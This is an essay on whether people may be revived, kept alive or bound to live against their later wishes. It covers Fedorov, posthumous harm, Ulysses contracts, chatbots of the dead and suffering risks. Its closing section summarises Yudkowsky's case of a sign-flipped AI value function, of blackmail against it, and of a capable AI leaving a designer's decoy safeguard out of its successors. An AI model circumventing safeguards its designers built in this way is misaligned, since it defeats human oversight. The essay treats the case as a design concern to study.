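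Most cases would be less clear, and several parts of the proposal favour refusing to let the person die. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be quicker to act on a future self's warnings than on its positive recommendations. He thought even very distant future selves should have a strong ability to say "You're going to predictably regret that!" A dead person cannot regret dying, so the warning would have to come from an imagined self who had lived on. Yudkowsky describes extrapolating a person by, for example, working out what they would think after growing up for another fifty years. That older self would be likely to object to dying if those years would go well under the AI's care, but might object to the delay if they would go badly.

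Other people's wishes could also count against the person, because Yudkowsky based the plan on humanity as a whole and accepted that a majority might overrule an individual. He gave the example of infants, whose own wishes, extrapolated alone, might not lead them to become ordinary adults, though he thought most people would want them to grow up anyway. In the same way, a large majority who could not bear the thought of anyone dying might agree to ban it. He guessed that the system would eventually adopt a bill of rights, but refused to write one himself because he expected to get some of the rights wrong.

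Other parts of the proposal favour letting people die. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI would set a few background rules that people could understand, rather than manage every detail of their lives. He named two stories about oppressively protective machines, *With Folded Hands* and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, as examples of what to avoid. He complained that the robots in the first protect human life but care nothing for liberty. He also wanted the AI to change any rule that people would come to hate. If a ban on dying would leave some people desperate after a thousand years, their despair would count against introducing it now, though perhaps not enough to outweigh a contented majority.

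Either side could cite two of his principles. The first is that the AI should keep people's options open where it cannot predict what they will decide. Letting someone die closes all their options, while refusing closes the one they asked for, for as long as the refusal lasts. The second is that when one person tries to help another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter. But he did not simply extend this to superintelligences. He thought that giving Fred a genie that would warn him about a dangerous wish and then grant it was hardly different from murdering him.

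Yudkowsky discouraged people from guessing what his proposal would lead to, and asked members of one mailing list to donate before arguing about it. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, and $200 bought a year. He also described the essay as already out of date. His proposal was a plan for a starting procedure that could replace itself, so it cannot show that a superintelligence would forbid or permit anything in particular.

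There may not even be a fact about what a person would want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans devoted to serving ants, who set up a council to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. Ants that understood physics would no longer be much like ants, so the question may have no answer, and the council might fall back on its own view of what is good for ants. Conitzer is not writing about death, but his worry applies to it. A woman of forty may be unable to imagine living for a million years, and a mind that could imagine it might be very unlike hers. A guardian AI that thought long lives were good could then decide that she "really" wanted one.

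Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation of a person's wishes short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. A guardian AI could restrict itself to short-distance grounds when refusing requests to die. It would then seldom have to refuse for long, because it could explain its reasons and the person would usually withdraw the request. If the person understood the explanation and still wanted to die, the AI could no longer claim to be acting on their wishes by refusing.

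## The view that the dead may be brought back without having agreed

Unlike a living person who asks to die, a dead person cannot argue with whoever decides for them, so anyone who revives them has to go by what they said while alive, or guess. Some people think the guess should nearly always be that the dead person would agree. They see revival as a debt the living owe to the dead or as a rescue, and people don't usually ask permission before repaying a debt or pulling someone out of a river.

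### A debt to the ancestors

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian, thought that humanity's "common task" was to raise everyone who had ever died. Russian has separate words for resurrection by God (*voskresenie*) and the active raising of the dead (*voskreshenie*). Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov built his philosophy on *voskreshenie*, which he thought God would accomplish through human work. Scientists would have to learn to gather the scattered particles of the dead, and humanity would spread to other planets.

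Fedorov based his argument partly on love. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, he thought one citizen or colleague could take another's place, but nobody could replace a loved relative, and remembering the dead was not the same as having them back. He also thought the living had treated the dead unjustly. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, describe his attack on the idea of progress, which he believed excused each generation for benefiting at the expense of those before it. He wrote during the great famines of the late nineteenth century, and wanted to rescue the victims of progress rather than honour their sacrifice.

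The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection* quotes Fedorov on "one's duty to the deceased fathers". But people can usually release others from a duty owed to them. A man who has lent his brother money can tell him to keep it. If the living owe the dead a new life, an ancestor who wrote that she wanted to stay dead has released them from that duty. To justify raising her anyway, Fedorov would have to treat life as what Feinberg called a mandatory right, one that its holder must exercise. Fedorov hoped that love would make people want to do their duty to others. Love may motivate the people who raise her, but it doesn't give her a reason to welcome being raised.

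In 1917 the theologian Sergius Bulgakov, who sympathised with Fedorov, criticised his plan to resurrect the dead. He was repelled by the thought of violently waking the dead from their rest. He also doubted that reassembling a man's atoms would bring back the same man. The result might be only a copy, even if it resembled him in every detail and believed it was him.

### The unconscious stranger

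A secular case for revival can start from emergency medicine. A doctor who finds a stranger unconscious and bleeding treats her at once, presuming that she would consent if she could. A supporter of revival can say that a woman whose brain has been preserved is in the same position, except that the doctors of her time did not know how to help. Turchin and Chernyakov point out that the medical meaning of death has already changed as doctors have learned to revive people after longer periods of clinical death.

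Unlike the doctor, however, a reviver may not have to act immediately. Turchin and Chernyakov say that tissue could last for millions of years at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which leaves plenty of time to look for evidence of what the woman wanted. Letters and recordings decay faster, so Turchin and Chernyakov want a future AI to start collecting such traces early, though collecting a person's records does not commit anyone to reviving that person.

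The doctor can also be fairly confident of what the stranger would want, because most patients who recover go home to their families. Someone revived after five hundred years might have no family or home. The small number of people who have signed up for cryonics is weak evidence that the rest would not want to return, since many may think it too expensive or doubt that it works.

The best argument for reviving someone who left no instructions is that there is no other way to ask whether they want to live. This can justify presuming their consent to being revived, but not to staying alive if they then want to die. Suppose a future society revived all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, and 95% of them were glad. About five billion would not be. If they were free to die, each would have lived only a short time against their will, but otherwise the society would be forcing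 five billion people to stay alive.

Presumed consent cannot justify waking someone who has already refused. An emergency doctor who finds a valid refusal of treatment in an unconscious stranger's bag can no longer presume that the stranger agrees. A reviver might object that people refuse out of ignorance, and this is sometimes true. A farmer who said in 1850 that he wanted to rest in peace was not considering revival by nanotechnology. But the objection does not apply to someone who has read Turchin and Chernyakov's list of revival methods and wants none of them, or to someone who made a settled choice to end their existence when they could have continued.

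### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

Ignoring a refusal is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and the person who refused is dead when the reviver begins. In a 1977 essay, Feinberg defined harm as the invasion of an interest, meaning something a person has a stake in. People have a stake in their reputations and their children's futures, which can be damaged after the people themselves die. Critics reply that an interest must belong to somebody, and that nothing can harm a person who will never experience any effect of it.

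Feinberg at first suggested that the victim was the interest itself, detached from its dead owner, which is hard to make sense of. He later drew on a better answer from the philosopher George Pitcher, who held that the victim is the person as she was when alive: "All wrongs committed against the dead are committed against their ante-mortem selves." In Hauskeller's (2017) example, someone who breaks a promise to a woman after her death wrongs the woman who received the promise, not a corpse.

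A later event can make something true of a person's life without changing the past. If a novelist's last book wins a prize a year after her death, it becomes true that she spent her final years writing a prizewinning book, though the prize does not change how those years felt. In the same way, reviving a woman who had spent years trying to prevent her revival would make it true that her efforts had failed.

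The philosopher James Stacey Taylor rejects all of this in *Death, posthumous harm, and bioethics*. He defends "full-blooded epicureanism", the view that death does not harm the person who dies and that nothing afterwards can harm or wrong them. *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that many practices, including wills, burial rites and charitable trusts, seem to assume the opposite. According to the chapter *Posthumous Harm*, Taylor's case relies on hedonism, the theory that only experiences make a life go better or worse. Anyone who agrees with Nagel that the contented man with a brain injury has suffered a misfortune will probably reject hedonism, and therefore Taylor's argument.

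Kultgen argues against the idea that events after death can harm people. If they can, small harms could accumulate for as long as anyone was able to inflict them. After enough centuries of petty slander, a woman who had a wonderful life might turn out to have had one not worth living. Kultgen thinks it better to give up the idea of posthumous harm than to accept this. Another response is that people can wrong the dead without making their lives any worse, just as breaking a promise is wrong even when it does no damage.

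To compare the two sides, suppose that Ana asked to be revived, Ruth said nothing about it and Clara refused. All three have well-preserved brains, and each would be the same person after revival.

On Pitcher's view, people who could easily revive Ana but leave her dead are frustrating an interest she had, and if they promised to revive her, they are also breaking their word. Reviving Clara wrongs the woman who wrote the refusal, even if she is delighted when she wakes. Ruth expressed no wish, but revival could still serve some of her interests, such as seeing her children again, and damage others, such as keeping her affairs private. Her revivers would have to estimate what she would have wanted.

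Taylor thinks posthumous benefits are as impossible as posthumous harms, so on this view nobody wrongs Ana by leaving her dead, and Fedorov's debt disappears. But Clara, if revived, would be alive and could therefore be harmed. A man who buries a bomb timed to explode in a hundred years harms people who did not exist when he buried it. Similarly, people who revive Clara harm her if her new life is miserable and she cannot leave it.

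Taylor's view is less clear about whether Clara's refusal matters in itself. If preservation only interrupted her life, her revivers treated a patient who had refused treatment, and an Epicurean can object to that as much as anyone. If she really died, her refusal does not matter in itself. An Epicurean might still want a general rule that revivers obey refusals, because it would reassure living people who dread revival. But that reason would not apply to a revival done in secret, or in a distant future when nobody alive dreaded revival.

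*Posthumous Harm* also describes a test from the philosopher Fred Feldman: something is bad for a person overall if they would have had a better life without it. If Clara enjoys a long and happy second life, reviving her is not bad for her overall by this test. A guardian AI concerned only with her good would therefore revive her. Someone who thinks Clara's life belonged to her could still call this wrong.

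### Rebuilding a person from records

Most of the dead left no preserved brain, so reviving them would mean reconstructing them from whatever else survives. Turchin and Chernyakov advise people who want to be reconstructed to record themselves constantly, write detailed descriptions of themselves and take psychological tests, which could easily produce tens of terabytes of data. A future AI might use the data to predict how the person would behave, much as a language model continues a text. Or it might simulate the person's whole life by starting from their DNA, recovered from a grave if necessary, giving a simulated child the same upbringing, and correcting the result wherever it departed from the known facts.

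The full version would simulate all of human history on a computer that used much of the sun's energy. Even so, Turchin and Chernyakov expect good results only for people who lived recently, because uncertainty about the past grows exponentially as records decay. The method would not work before some date. DNA contains no memories, and letters contain only what their writers chose to include, so many different private lives could fit the same surviving facts, and the AI could not tell which was real.

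The AI could fill the gaps at random. Turchin and Chernyakov imagine a man named John whose surname was either Smith or Simpson, and an AI that picks one using a quantum random number generator. If every possible outcome happens in some parallel world, the AI in at least one of them recreates the right John. They also suggest that AIs in different worlds could in effect resurrect each other's dead. This depends on parallel worlds existing, which physicists dispute, and John's family would still meet a man whose personality was partly the result of chance.

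Simulating history would also be a strange way to rescue the dead, because if the simulated people were conscious, its wars and famines would hurt them. Fedorov's victims of progress, or people exactly like them, would have to suffer everything a second time before anyone saved them. And the simulation could not easily leave out people who had refused revival. If Clara had refused but her husband had asked for it, an AI reproducing forty years of their marriage would have to include a simulated Clara.

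Turchin and Chernyakov describe a less demanding method that grieving relatives might accept, in which the AI produces any mind that meets the family's expectations. The less the family remembers, the fewer details the AI has to match. Turchin and Chernyakov call the result "immortality for others" and admit that a mother wants her actual child, not someone who only looks and acts like him.

### The same person or a new one

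Turchin and Chernyakov separate two questions about a reconstruction: how similar it is to the original, which someone could in principle measure, and whether even an exact copy of a person would *be* that person. They say philosophers are divided on the second question and that no measurement can settle it at present.

If a good enough reconstruction is the same person, what applied to the preserved brains applies here too. Clara would probably object as soon as she woke, because an accurate reconstruction would include the opinions that made her refuse. Her revivers could avoid this only by making the reconstruction less accurate.

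If the reconstruction is a new person, Ana has not received what she asked for, and her family may stop looking for a better method because they believe they have her back. Clara has stayed dead as she wished, but somebody has used her private letters to create a woman who speaks in her name. On Pitcher's view, this could wrong Clara much as slander would. Whether a reconstruction wrongs Ruth depends on how much she would have minded it. On Taylor's view, reconstruction wrongs none of the three.

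On either view, creating the new woman could wrong her. She would remember a childhood that belonged to someone else, or to nobody, and other people might expect her to love a stranger's husband. She would have her own claim to live or to die. If she had been modelled on Clara, Clara's refusal of revival would not justify deleting her, because that refusal was not about her.

Revivers would not know which account of identity was true. This matters little for Clara, whom they would probably wrong either way. Ana may have been willing to risk that the woman who woke up would be someone else. Ruth's case is harder because nobody knows whether she would have accepted that risk.

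### Today's chatbots of the dead

The nearest existing practice is making chatbots and avatars that imitate dead people. They produce words in someone's style or voice but do not revive the person, and nobody has shown that any of the dead person's experience continues in them. But their makers already have to decide what counts as permission and who may object.

*Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares four cases. John Vlahos, who was dying, recorded about twelve hours of interviews, and his son James used them to build a program that answered mainly with his father's own stories and recordings. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could make a talking version of him. He welcomed the project, but his wife was unsure whether she would use it. Joshua Barbeau used old messages from his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, to simulate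 her on a service called Project December, and there is no public record that she had agreed to be simulated. In 2024 a stranger's synthetic video showed the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family, and he asked for the video to be removed.

Shi and DiFranzo also audited 93 products. They read what each provider published, such as its terms, help pages and app-store listing, and one person coded the information by a fixed set of rules. They called information "thin" if it was missing, vague or too general for an outsider to work out the procedure. Information was thin on consent or authority for 82 products, on how to object for 82, and on deleting or exporting the data for 77. For 53 products, the provider relied on the word of whoever uploaded the material. Only 11 had a reasonably clear published process for reporting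 impersonation or having something taken down.

The total of 93 covers more than chatbots of dead people, since it includes 24 static memorial sites, 17 services for dead pets and 23 general tools for imitating a voice or personality. Only the other 29 offer a person some kind of digital afterlife. The consent figure is no better for these 29. Information was thin for 51 of the 53 products about dead humans. Those 51 include all 24 memorial sites, so information must have been thin for 27 of the 29 afterlife services.

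The audit measured only what outsiders can find out. Shi and DiFranzo did not open accounts or submit deletion requests, so some providers may have good safeguards that they do not advertise, though these would be little use to a relative who has no account and wants to know where to complain. The searches were mostly in English, and nobody independently repeated the coding. When Shi and DiFranzo left out the 20 products they were least sure about, the proportions hardly changed: 64 of the remaining 73 offered little on consent, 62 on objections and 58 on deletion or export.

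### Saying no in advance

According to Shi and DiFranzo, the legal scholar Edina Harbinja and colleagues proposed an enforceable "do not bot me" clause in 2023. It would let people forbid others to make such a bot of them after they die, which would protect people like Clara. But a provider that relies on the uploader's word might never learn of the clause, so it would work much better if providers had to check for one before building a bot.

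Existing law covers parts of the problem. Shi and DiFranzo list two California laws. AB 1836 deals with digital replicas of dead people in certain expressive works, and AB 2602 restricts some contracts for replicas. The EU's AI Act requires transparency about some synthetic content, and China has rules on providing and labelling it. Labelling a video as artificial does not help someone who never wanted it made. These laws concern imitations, so they leave open whether anyone may bring back an actual person. Someone who does not want to be revived might also tell whoever stores their brain to stop preserving it.

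Turchin and Chernyakov advise people who hope for revival to say so in writing, in case a future AI takes it into account. Their article does not discuss people who would refuse, but an AI that gave weight to a written request for revival would have the same reason to give weight to a written refusal. If more people left either kind of note, there would be fewer whose wishes the AI had to guess.

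## The view that people may bind themselves in advance to stay alive or be revived

Someone who becomes suicidal from time to time could ask a controller to keep her alive through those periods whatever she says, and to restore her from a backup if she dies in one. A written refusal of revival takes effect only when its author can no longer argue, but she wants this instruction followed even while she is alive and arguing against it. Supporters of this arrangement can accept that a person's life belongs to her, because she gives the order herself. But she is also the person who later objects, so the controller has to decide which of her instructions to follow.

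### Tied to the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story as his model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Verbeek's (2007) summary of Elster's definition, a person binds herself if she acts now to reduce her later options. A Ulysses contract is an instruction that a person wants others to enforce even if she later objects.

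Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer's story this is fairly easy, because the sailors know that the song causes the begging, that the begging will stop once the ship is out of earshot, and that Ulysses will then be glad they ignored him. The question is much harder when nobody knows why a person has changed her mind or whether she will change it back.

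In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns his wound closed. Ahab begs them not to do it, though he knows the burning will save his life. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. He then realised that his thanks would not prove they had done right, and he distrusted his own confidence because he was not about to be burned. The same doubt applies to anyone who signs a Ulysses contract while comfortable and whose later self must endure the consequences.

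Schelling thought American law gave people little help in binding themselves. A guest at a weight-loss camp could beg the staff not to let him leave, but they had to release him if he later asked. A promise has to be made to someone else, because a person can always release himself from a promise to himself. Schelling thought this left a gap, since people value the freedom to make binding contracts with others and might also benefit from binding themselves. But he wanted only cautious experiments, and expected that reasonable rules might take generations to work out.

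### The Dutch self-binding directive

People have taken the idea furthest in psychiatry. Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that she will refuse treatment when an episode begins and regret it when the episode ends. She can use a self-binding directive to authorise treatment despite that refusal. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, such directives differ from ordinary ones in that both the patient and a member of the treatment team sign them, and the patient cannot revoke them in the circumstances they were written for.

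The Netherlands is one of the few countries with a law on these directives. It introduced the law in 2008, and the rules are now part of its Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, which compares three countries, and Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, describe how the scheme works:

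1. A patient aged 16 or over writes the directive with the professional who treats her. An independent physician checks that she has the mental capacity to do so.
2. She specifies the signs that should bring it into force, the treatment she wants, the longest it may last and the conditions that would end it sooner. She also names a contact person and sets a date when the directive expires.
3. If the signs appear and she refuses treatment, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case, and a judge decides whether to authorise it.
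4. If she wants to change or cancel the directive before it expires, she has to meet the same conditions as when she wrote it.

Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in an interview study of Dutch patients and professionals, note that completion rates for directives have remained very low and that professionals rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. The judge's authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time much of the harm may have happened. Staff may also be unable to find the document in a crisis (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). So the Dutch law is a useful model of how to write a Ulysses contract, but there is little experience of enforcing one.

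### What people with bipolar disorder think

In autumn 2017, the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. One question was whether a person's advance care plan should be respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder in the final sample, 77% thought this was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it.

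Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that the wish to die felt like a true desire during each episode, but that they were often extraordinarily grateful to be alive afterwards. Of the 65 who were opposed, 40% thought that their thinking when unwell was still valid, and one valued their manic periods as happy and productive. Some people on both sides worried that a plan would go out of date.

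Being detained involuntarily had not obviously turned people against the idea. Of those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been detained, compared with 25% of opponents. But only about 6% of the people on the mailing list, including carers, completed a questionnaire, and those who did may have been unusually interested in planning ahead. They also read at the start of the question that some people thought such a statement was a good idea, which may have encouraged them to agree.

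Ruhr University Bochum reports that people interviewed in later research in Germany, the Netherlands and England also saw more advantages than disadvantages. Everyone in these studies was considering illness that comes and goes. Their support is good evidence that many people want protection from an episode, but nobody asked them whether they would want to bind themselves for decades.

### A contract for two hundred years

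Suppose that Helen, who is 40, has had several severe depressions. She wanted to die during each one and was glad afterwards that she had not died. She signs a contract with the operator of a medical system that can keep her alive indefinitely. For the next 200 years, the operator must prevent her from ending her life and revive her if she succeeds, whatever she says at the time. At 150 she asks to die, with 90 years left on the contract.

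If Helen is three weeks into another depression, her contract is working as she intended. She knew what these episodes were like, expected to object, and had good reason to think the objection would pass. The operator should treat the depression and ask her again when she has recovered.

Suppose instead that Helen is well. Her last depression ended sixty years ago. She has wanted to stop living for the past twenty years, and the doctors and friends she has discussed it with find her clear-headed. The operator can no longer explain her request as a symptom. Nor can it say that it is waiting for the real Helen to return, because she has been this way for two decades.

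Dutch law already shows that a state can protect people in a crisis without treating every wish to die as a crisis. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain that a judge can authorise compulsory psychiatric care only if the patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm, and the care is proportionate and a last resort. If Helen is healthy, she would not meet the first condition. Dutch law also allows doctors to help someone die if the request is voluntary and well considered, and the person's suffering is unbearable with no reasonable alternative. Gloeckler and colleagues note that this can include people whose suffering comes from mental illness, after an additional assessment by an independent psychiatrist. Helen might not qualify, since she may not be suffering unbearably.

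### Which Helen has authority

According to Schelling, Elster thought that when a person has two conflicting selves, usually only one plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which thinks only about the present. He saw this as a reason to treat the planner as authentic. This test favours Helen at 40 over Helen in a depression, but not over Helen at 150, who can plan just as well and has far more experience.

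Philosophers have debated a similar conflict in dementia. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) asks why anyone should respect a decision that is bad for the person making it. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin finds this inadequate because people are also free to do things they know are bad for them. He prefers the answer that autonomy lets people shape their whole lives according to their own values.

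On that view, a competent woman who refuses in advance to have her life prolonged if she develops dementia is deciding what kind of life she will have led. Dworkin concludes that respecting her autonomy means following the refusal, even if she later has severe dementia and pleads for treatment. He calls this precedent autonomy, and admits that the result would outrage many people.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that carers should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she appeals to the shortcomings of deciding in advance and the duty to protect people with disabilities. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's assumption that dementia patients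 have lost the capacity for autonomy. If she is right, a patient's present wishes may deserve respect for the same reason that her earlier ones did.

Dworkin and Dresser discussed instructions to let someone die, whereas Helen's contract is an instruction to keep her alive. If Helen had severe dementia at 150 and kept asking to die, precedent autonomy would favour enforcing the contract. Dresser's concern for the patient's present life would also favour enforcement if Helen were mostly content, but could count against it if she were frightened and in pain every day.

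If Helen is competent, even Dworkin would let her change her mind. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. The man is then about to die and begs for a transfusion. Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him if he is still competent, even if they are confident he will be appalled the next day, because the plea is a fresh exercise of his autonomy. Helen's decision at 150 has a stronger claim to respect than the man's plea, since she has thought about it for twenty years.

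Dworkin's rule is also a problem for short contracts. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that people usually intend these contracts to apply while the patient is probably still legally competent. Doctors want to act before an episode becomes severe, when the patient may still understand her situation well enough to refuse. A brief hold could still be justified while someone assesses her competence, but if she is competent, Dworkin's argument implies that she should be released.

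The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a different reason to doubt a very long contract. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that what matters in survival is the connections between earlier and later stages of a life, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can weaken over time. Helen at 150 may remember little of being 40 and share few of the aims she had then. Parfit thought people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to someone else, and it would be wrong for Helen to make a stranger live another 90 years.

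But Parfit described a case that seems to support the operator. A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will do this, which can be cancelled only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. When he later does, she may feel that only the young man could release her from her promise, and that he no longer exists. Helen's operator could say the same about the woman who signed at 40.

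This defence does not work for Helen's contract. If Helen at 150 is the same person who signed, the operator made its promise to her, and she can release the operator from it. If she has changed too much to do that, she has also changed too much for the operator to claim that she agreed to be kept alive. The Russian's wife only stops her husband from keeping some land. He is still free to do as he likes with his life.

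### Giving up freedom for good

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. People should normally be left to make their own choices because their liberty matters, but a man who sells himself gives up all his future liberty, which defeats the reason for respecting his choice. Schelling notes that the American constitution similarly prevents people from voluntarily entering into involuntary servitude.

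Helen has given up much less than a slave has. She can work, travel and marry as she pleases, and her contract will end. Mill's argument therefore has more force against a contract that lasts for ever, or one that lets the operator decide where she lives or edit her wish to leave. But Mill thought his reasoning applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any contract, except one about money, should leave people with no freedom at all to withdraw. He also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal relations or services should bind people only for a limited time.

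Mill's argument is more convincing as an objection to placing a future person in someone else's power than as an objection to every irreversible choice. Someone who wants to forbid suicide could also use it, since death ends all later use of liberty. But a slave may spend decades wanting to leave and unable to, while a dead person is under nobody's control.

### Who asked for the signature

Schelling worried most that people would be pressed into binding themselves. He imagined couples applying for a marriage licence and being offered the option of giving up divorce for ever. Few people could refuse in front of the person they were about to marry, so nobody could be sure that those who accepted had done so freely. He made a similar point about supposedly voluntary lie-detector tests, which people can't refuse without seeming to have something to hide.

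A contract to stay alive would create the same problem. An employer that paid for a worker's rejuvenation might want a guarantee of a century's work. A life insurer could charge much more to anyone who would not sign, and a husband might ask why his wife still wanted to be able to leave him by dying. One opponent in the bipolar survey described a very controlling family and found the thought of a permanent commitment daunting.

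Other people can have a fair interest in a promise to stay alive. Helen's husband may have extended his own life because she said she would be there. Schelling suggested that contracts of self-restraint might be less threatening if people who broke them only had to pay damages and could not be forced to comply. Helen could agree that her husband would receive part of her estate if she ended her life early. This would give him some compensation and leave her free to die, provided that the penalty did not fall on children or others who had promised nothing.

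### Agreeing to be revived

A person can also make a contract about revival. Permission to revive her is easy to respect, because it only removes a reason not to do so. A binding instruction would require others to revive her even if she later refused. Suppose Helen signs one at 40, and at 80, in good health, writes that she does not want to be revived. On Dworkin's principle, the later refusal should prevail, since she changed her mind while competent. The earlier instruction might still override a refusal she wrote while depressed.

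A short Ulysses contract could be more useful after revival. Someone who woke up five centuries after her death might be confused, grieving and frightened, and might want to die before she had learned anything about her new life. She could agree beforehand to wait three months, with help, before making a final decision. Like Ulysses, she would be binding herself for a limited time against a disturbance she could foresee. But if the person who woke up was a new person rather than Helen, that person would not have agreed to anything.

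### Terms for a fair contract

An expiry date can keep people from being bound by a much younger self or an outdated plan, but only if it comes soon enough. Helen's 200-year contract has one, but it doesn't help her at 150. If she had to renew every five years, she would never be bound by an instruction more than five years old. Renewal should require her to act, since a contract that renewed automatically could continue long after she had stopped wanting it. A short term also helps someone who signed under pressure, because she could let the contract lapse without announcing that she was cancelling it.

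A cap on how long the operator can hold someone answers Mill's objection more directly. Helen might allow the operator to hold her for up to six months after she asks to die. She would also need a cap on the total, say twelve months in any ten years, or the operator could begin a new hold as soon as the last one ended. Even with both caps, it would be unacceptable to keep her in agony for six months, so the contract also needs conditions that end a hold early, like those in a Dutch directive.

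Helen can show that her wish is settled through independent review. Schelling thought that if someone in confinement screamed to be let out, an inspector should find out why. The reviewer should interview Helen alone, both when she signs and when she objects, and should not depend on the operator for pay. Schelling also suggested making people ratify a contract three times, with intervals between, which would prevent some hasty signatures. An employer or insurer could wait out the intervals, so the law would have to forbid them from asking for such a contract.

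Review does not help if the contract is unreasonable. A reviewer who found Helen healthy and certain at 150 would still have to hold her to the original terms, because she agreed that the operator should ignore even a settled decision. The contract therefore has to let her cancel it whenever she is competent.

Schelling thought private enforcement of these contracts would be less dangerous than government enforcement. This seems less true of an operator that controls a person's body or the computer she runs on, because she cannot walk out and then sue it. Helen would need a court that could order the operator to release her, and a way to reach that court while the operator was holding her.

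## The view that inescapable suffering is the outcome to avoid first

Helen's contract could hold her for ninety years after she asked to die, but it would end. Some people think that anyone planning for powerful AI or very long lives should first rule out suffering that is inescapable. They may agree with Nagel that death is a great loss, but they deny that it is the worst thing that can happen. They would give up a fair number of good years to make inescapable suffering less likely.

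Death now limits any one person's suffering to little more than a century, and compulsory existence would remove that limit. The unhappy resident of Story's virtual world lives through 500,000 years, which end only when the owner stops running the world.

### One trapped person and an astronomical number

People who study extreme future suffering usually focus on a much larger danger, called an s-risk or suffering risk, which is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any in history. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* takes its definition from Althaus and Gloor, who wrote of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Its examples include wild animals that settlers spread through the universe and digital minds that do the computing for an interstellar civilisation. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer. Hardly any of the victims in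 these examples would be people alive today.

The guide compares s-risks to factory farming. People killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Most of those animals live for only weeks or months, so the scale of their suffering comes from their number rather than the length of their lives. A right to exit would not help them, because they cannot ask for it.

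A single trapped person is not an s-risk, however long the trap lasts by human standards. But if Story's virtual world had a million unhappy residents, together they would live through 500 billion years, about as many as today's eight billion people live through in 62 years. Someone who cared only about their own future would have good reason to fear being one of those residents and little reason to worry about animals on distant planets, while someone who wanted to prevent as much suffering as possible might put the animals first.

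How much priority s-risks deserve depends partly on how suffering compares with happiness. Some negative utilitarians think that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. On that view, nobody should revive the dead while there is any chance of a trap, even if billions would be glad to return. This is hard to accept, since people knowingly risk terrible pain for the sake of good things when they have children or climb mountains. A milder view is that suffering deserves extra weight but enough happiness can still outweigh it, and this may be enough to make long traps among the first outcomes to avoid.

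Another view, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable person is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral. If a person reconstructed from records is a new person, then on this view her possible happiness is no reason to create her, but the risk that she will suffer with no way out is a reason not to.

Classical utilitarians would weigh happiness against suffering, so the odds matter more to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Its main answer to the objection that nobody can tell which actions today would reduce suffering in the far future is to look for near-term choices that would be very hard to reverse, such as which goals to give the first AI powerful enough to stop anyone from changing them. Building a virtual world without an exit might be another example.

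### Keeping AI designs away from fates worse than death

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposed a principle for designing AI to avoid these outcomes. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wants every AI design to differ so much from any design that poses this risk that no simple mistake could turn one into the other.

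Suppose engineers wrote down exactly what people value, as a function V that scores every possible future, and built an AI to make the score as high as possible. If an error reversed the sign of V, the AI would make the score as low as possible. Because V describes people's values exactly, the result would be the future they would hate most. Even if the sign were correct, an enemy could blackmail the AI by threatening to bring about the future V scored lowest.

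Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy, in which the engineers could tell the AI that the worst possible event is someone writing a certain meaningless number on a piece of paper. If the AI's goals were then reversed, it would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But a capable AI would notice that this event was likely only because it had been told to treat it as the worst outcome, so it would leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

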